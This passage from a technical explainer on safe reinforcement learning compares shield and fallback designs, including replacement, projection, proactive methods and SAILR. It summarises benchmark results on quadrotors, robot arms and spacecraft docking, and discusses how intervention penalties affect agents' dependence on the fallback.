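Krasowski and colleagues also tested replacement with a failsafe controller, and report the results in the appendix. Averaged over the two versions of PPO, TD3 and SAC, the finished quadrotor agents performed as follows:

| Replacement | Score, naive | Interventions, naive | Score, penalty | Interventions, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random safe action | −0.22 | 10.5% | −0.19 | 7.0% |
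| Failsafe action | −0.27 | 22.5% | −0.22 | 4.5% |

Random replacement scored slightly better on average and in six of the eight comparisons. The differences were small compared with the variation between test episodes, so they do not show that random replacement is better in general.

The penalty had a much larger effect on interventions when the replacement action came from the failsafe controller than when it was a random safe action. One likely reason is that random safe actions are often poor, so the agent already has an incentive to avoid being overruled, and a competent failsafe controller removes that incentive. An agent that learns from naive records can then leave difficult moments to the fallback, and it gains more by doing so when the fallback is better at the task.

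Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found the opposite ranking in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*. According to Krasowski and colleagues, both kinds of replacement started out better than an unprotected agent, and the failsafe version outperformed the sampled one.

Both results can be right, because the ranking depends on how good the failsafe action is for the task. Suppose a building needs 100 kW of heat. A heat pump supplies up to 80 kW at 4 cents per kWh, and a boiler supplies the rest at 10 cents. A fallback that always uses the heat pump first costs €5.20 an hour. A random safe split, with the heat pump anywhere between zero and full power, costs €7.60 on average. Both keep the building warm, but the fallback does so at a lower cost. The quadrotor's failsafe controller, by contrast, only has to keep it inside the invariant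 set, which need not bring it closer to its target. Repeating the same manoeuvre also gives the agent less varied experience than random safe actions do.

Under a tight deadline, the failsafe action may be the only option. The small differences in the quadrotor task suggest that using a failsafe action reduces performance only slightly there, if training includes a penalty.

### Gradients through a safeguard

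Many algorithms improve a policy by calculating a gradient, which gives how to change the action slightly to raise the estimated return. A safety mechanism can remove this information.

With projection, the rover at 0.6 m brakes at 1.9 m/s² whenever the agent proposes anything gentler. Changing the proposal from holding speed to braking at 0.5 m/s² does not change what the rover does. The gradient of the return with respect to the proposal is therefore zero, and an algorithm that relies on this gradient, such as TD3, gets no indication that the agent should brake harder. If the replacement action does not depend on the proposal, the gradient is zero for every blocked action.

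When the action has several components, projection removes only part of the gradient. If the edge of the verified set is flat and **n** is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it, a gradient **g** becomes

**g** − (**n** · **g**)**n**.

Suppose a drone proposes to fly north-east, and a wall blocks the eastward part. The drone can still learn whether to fly faster or slower to the north, but it gets no information about the eastward part of its proposal.

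A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the missing signal. If the rover's agent is penalized 0.1 for each m/s² of correction, the penalty is 0.19 for holding speed and 0.09 for braking at 1 m/s², and it keeps falling as the agent brakes harder, until the action passes. A constant penalty is the same for every blocked action and changes only at the boundary between blocked and allowed actions. In practice, a neural network smooths this jump, which may be why a constant penalty was enough in the benchmark.

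Krasowski and colleagues cite OptLayer, a 2018 method by Pham and colleagues that adds the safeguard's projection to the policy network as a final layer, so that training accounts for the correction. It requires linear constraints and a linear model. They also cite a 2020 analysis by Gros and colleagues, which found that Q-learning needs no change if it uses naive records. Policy gradient algorithms, however, must include the projection in the gradient to learn stably.

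Even an exact gradient is zero wherever the safeguard's action does not depend on the one the agent proposed, so including the projection in the gradient does not by itself teach the agent to stay within the verified set. Krasowski and colleagues leave open whether practical systems need this correction or whether a penalty is enough.

### Changing the action before the fallback has to

Adding a penalty for each failsafe intervention is simple, but choosing its size is hard. Thumm and colleagues tried different penalties while training a PPO agent with their shield on the Safety Gym button task. A penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided the shield above all else, and its performance collapsed.

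A simple calculation shows how the behaviour can change so abruptly. Suppose a route past some obstacles earns 0.5 more reward than a detour, before penalties, but triggers the shield ten times. If the penalty is 0.01 each time, the agent loses 0.1 in total and keeps taking the route, but if it is 0.1, the agent loses 1 and takes the detour. If every useful route passes near an obstacle, the agent may learn to stay where it is. The constant penalty in the quadrotor benchmark worked without careful tuning, but the task there was to hover at a fixed point, which doesn't require the agent to go near danger.

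Thumm and colleagues therefore developed two methods that change a risky action before it starts. Their shield checks one short step of the movement at a time and stops the robot if a check fails. The new methods also check the whole action in advance, including a full stop at the end. If this longer check fails, the robot would probably have to stop partway through the action.

*Proactive replacement* then draws new actions at random and uses the first one that passes. After a fixed number of failures, it uses a neutral action, such as leaving the robot's target position unchanged. *Proactive projection* chooses a new destination instead. It adds the robot's radius to the edges of the space that obstacles could occupy, draws a straight line from the robot to where the action would take it, and picks the furthest point on that line the robot can reach without touching the enlarged space.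 If the robot is already inside that space, the destination is the nearest point outside. The program then plans a path to the destination and checks it. If the path fails, the program tries a limited number of shorter ones before using the neutral action.

In the earlier example of a rover with a person 2 m ahead, the person could walk 1.6 m towards the rover before the rover finishes its action and stops. If we ignore their sizes, only the first 0.4 m are certain to stay clear, so proactive projection would send the rover to a point 0.4 m ahead. If the person turned away, the agent's original action would have been safe. Proactive projection reduces emergency stops but is sometimes more cautious than necessary.

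Because the shield still checks every step, the program can safely give up the search for a better action if it takes too long.

Thumm and colleagues compared proactive projection and proactive replacement with constrained reinforcement learning, which penalizes each intervention and automatically raises the penalty while their total is above a limit. They trained the agents for two million steps on each of four Safety Gym tasks, with ten seeds. Proactive projection greatly reduced interventions in all four tasks and lowered the return only slightly. Proactive replacement helped less because its random search often found no action that passed. The constrained agent got a lower return than the one with proactive projection, but it learned to press fewer wrong buttons, a mistake that the shield could not prevent.

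In the simulated task with a robot arm and a person, both proactive methods reduced interventions from 2.5% to about 0.25% of steps. Performance fell slightly with projection and not at all with replacement. The constrained agent failed to learn a useful policy, even after extensive tuning. The extra computation was generally small, but replacement was sometimes much slower when it found no suitable action. Allowing fewer attempts would shorten these searches.

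### Agents that come to depend on the fallback

If the fallback always handles dangerous situations, the agent may never learn to handle them. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 agents and evaluating them with and without their safety mechanism. An agent that performs well only with the mechanism has become dependent on it.

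The agents balanced a pendulum or docked a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from its target and has to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The safety mechanism enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches the target. An agent could, for instance, learn to keep thrusting towards the target and rely on the fallback to brake.

The table shows the success rates of PPO agents that trained with a Simplex-type fallback, which simulates a backup controller before accepting each action:

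| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with fallback | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum agents succeeded every time, with or without the fallback. In the docking tasks, the penalty made agents less likely to become dependent on the fallback but did not reliably prevent it. Even when only the random seed differed, some agents became dependent and others did not, so one good training run does not show that a method avoids dependence.

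Agents trained in three dimensions without a penalty had an average return of −33 even with the fallback active, which is hard to explain. Under the published reward function, only breaking the speed limit can lower the return that much, and the fallback was supposed to prevent this. Either the fallback did not fully enforce the limit or the return included something else, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

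Hamilton and colleagues found that the most effective training method used no fallback, only a penalty for violating the constraints. This is possible in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. For training that has to be safe throughout, they recommend a fallback with a penalty for each intervention. The fallbacks that worked best had a precomputed safe region, waited until the last moment, and then took over completely. Mechanisms that corrected actions earlier and more gently left the agent less room to explore and needed more training data. This agrees with the quadrotor benchmark, where replacement also did better than projection.

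Dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, but the comparison is not very informative because the docking reward had been designed for PPO and SAC struggled to learn the task. The researchers also tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found that some had given the protected agents easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Once they removed these advantages, almost all the reported improvement disappeared.

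An agent that always keeps its safety mechanism, as the Atari agents kept their Blocker, can safely depend on it as long as the mechanism works. But if the fallback fails or starts too late, an agent that depends on it is no help. Dependence also makes the machine spend more of its time on emergency manoeuvres.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes agents that are meant to keep their fallback. They choose a control command and how long to wait before the next one, so that the controller communicates less often. A safety mechanism overrides risky choices, and the agent receives a penalty each time. Training without the override and the penalty shortened the average interval between commands from 0.385 to 0.266 s for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 s for a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 s for a quadrotor. Control of the cart and the quadrotor also became much less accurate. The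 fallback evidently helped, but the experiment removed the override and the penalty together, so it does not show which mattered more.

Another of the paper's experiments produced a good but misleading result. With the pendulum's waiting time fixed and the agent learning only the command, the safety mechanism intervened in 80.6% of steps, so the combined system behaved like its fallback, a linear quadratic regulator. A high score for an agent with a fallback is therefore little evidence of the agent's own ability unless the intervention rate is also known.

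### Training an agent to work without its fallback

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that uses a backup policy during training and aims to produce an agent that is safe without it after training. This is useful if the backup needs resources available only in training, such as a powerful computer for planning.

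SAILR compares two estimates of the probability of failure. One assumes the agent takes its action and the backup policy then takes over, and the other assumes the backup policy takes over immediately. The difference is the action's *advantage*, measured in danger rather than reward. If the agent's action is too much more dangerous than the backup's, the backup policy takes control.

At 0.6 m, the rover will certainly collide if it holds its speed for one period, but not if it brakes immediately. The advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, so the backup policy intervenes. At 0.8 m, the rover can still stop after holding its speed for one period, so the advantage is zero and the agent may continue. Model predictive shielding makes the same comparison with a known model, whereas SAILR can use learned estimates.

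SAILR differs from the other methods mainly in what the agent learns from an intervention. In its training data, the episode ends with a reward of −1 when the backup policy intervenes. The backup policy then brings the real machine to safety, but the agent gets no credit for anything that happens after the intervention begins. It therefore can't gain reward from a fallback that performs well, as an agent trained on naive records can.

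Ordinary rewards in SAILR lie between 0 and 1, so any sequence of permitted actions is worth at least 0, which is better than the −1 penalty for an intervention. A permitted action always exists, because the backup policy's own choice cannot be worse than itself. The best policy for the altered training problem therefore never triggers an intervention. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for this policy, and Wagener and colleagues used PPO. In their simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than the standard safe-learning methods, and its final policies performed well without the backup.

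The paper also proves two limits on how bad the final policy can be. Suppose the algorithm finds a policy whose return in the altered problem is within ε of the best possible. Its return in the original problem is then lower than that of any comparison policy by at most

2P/(1 − γ) + ε,

where P is the probability that SAILR would overrule the comparison policy at some point. Its probability of failure is at most ε higher than that of the backup policy.

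With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If SAILR would overrule the best safe policy in 1% of runs, the agent loses at most 2 points plus ε. If it would do so in half of all runs, the limit on the loss rises to 100 points plus ε, which is useless. An overly cautious backup policy can therefore still reduce the agent's return, even though the agent eventually works without it.

The limit on failures is also hard to meet. If the backup policy fails in 0.1% of runs and the final policy may fail in at most 1%, ε must not exceed 0.009. The algorithm would have to come within a ten-thousandth of the highest possible return, which generally can't be confirmed for a neural network. The theorem explains why the method tends to produce safe agents, but it does not establish that a particular agent is safe.

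The definition of failure also discounts later failures, so a failure after t steps counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a crash after 500 steps (50 seconds) counts for less than 0.7%, so a rover that always crashed at that point would still meet a limit of 1%.
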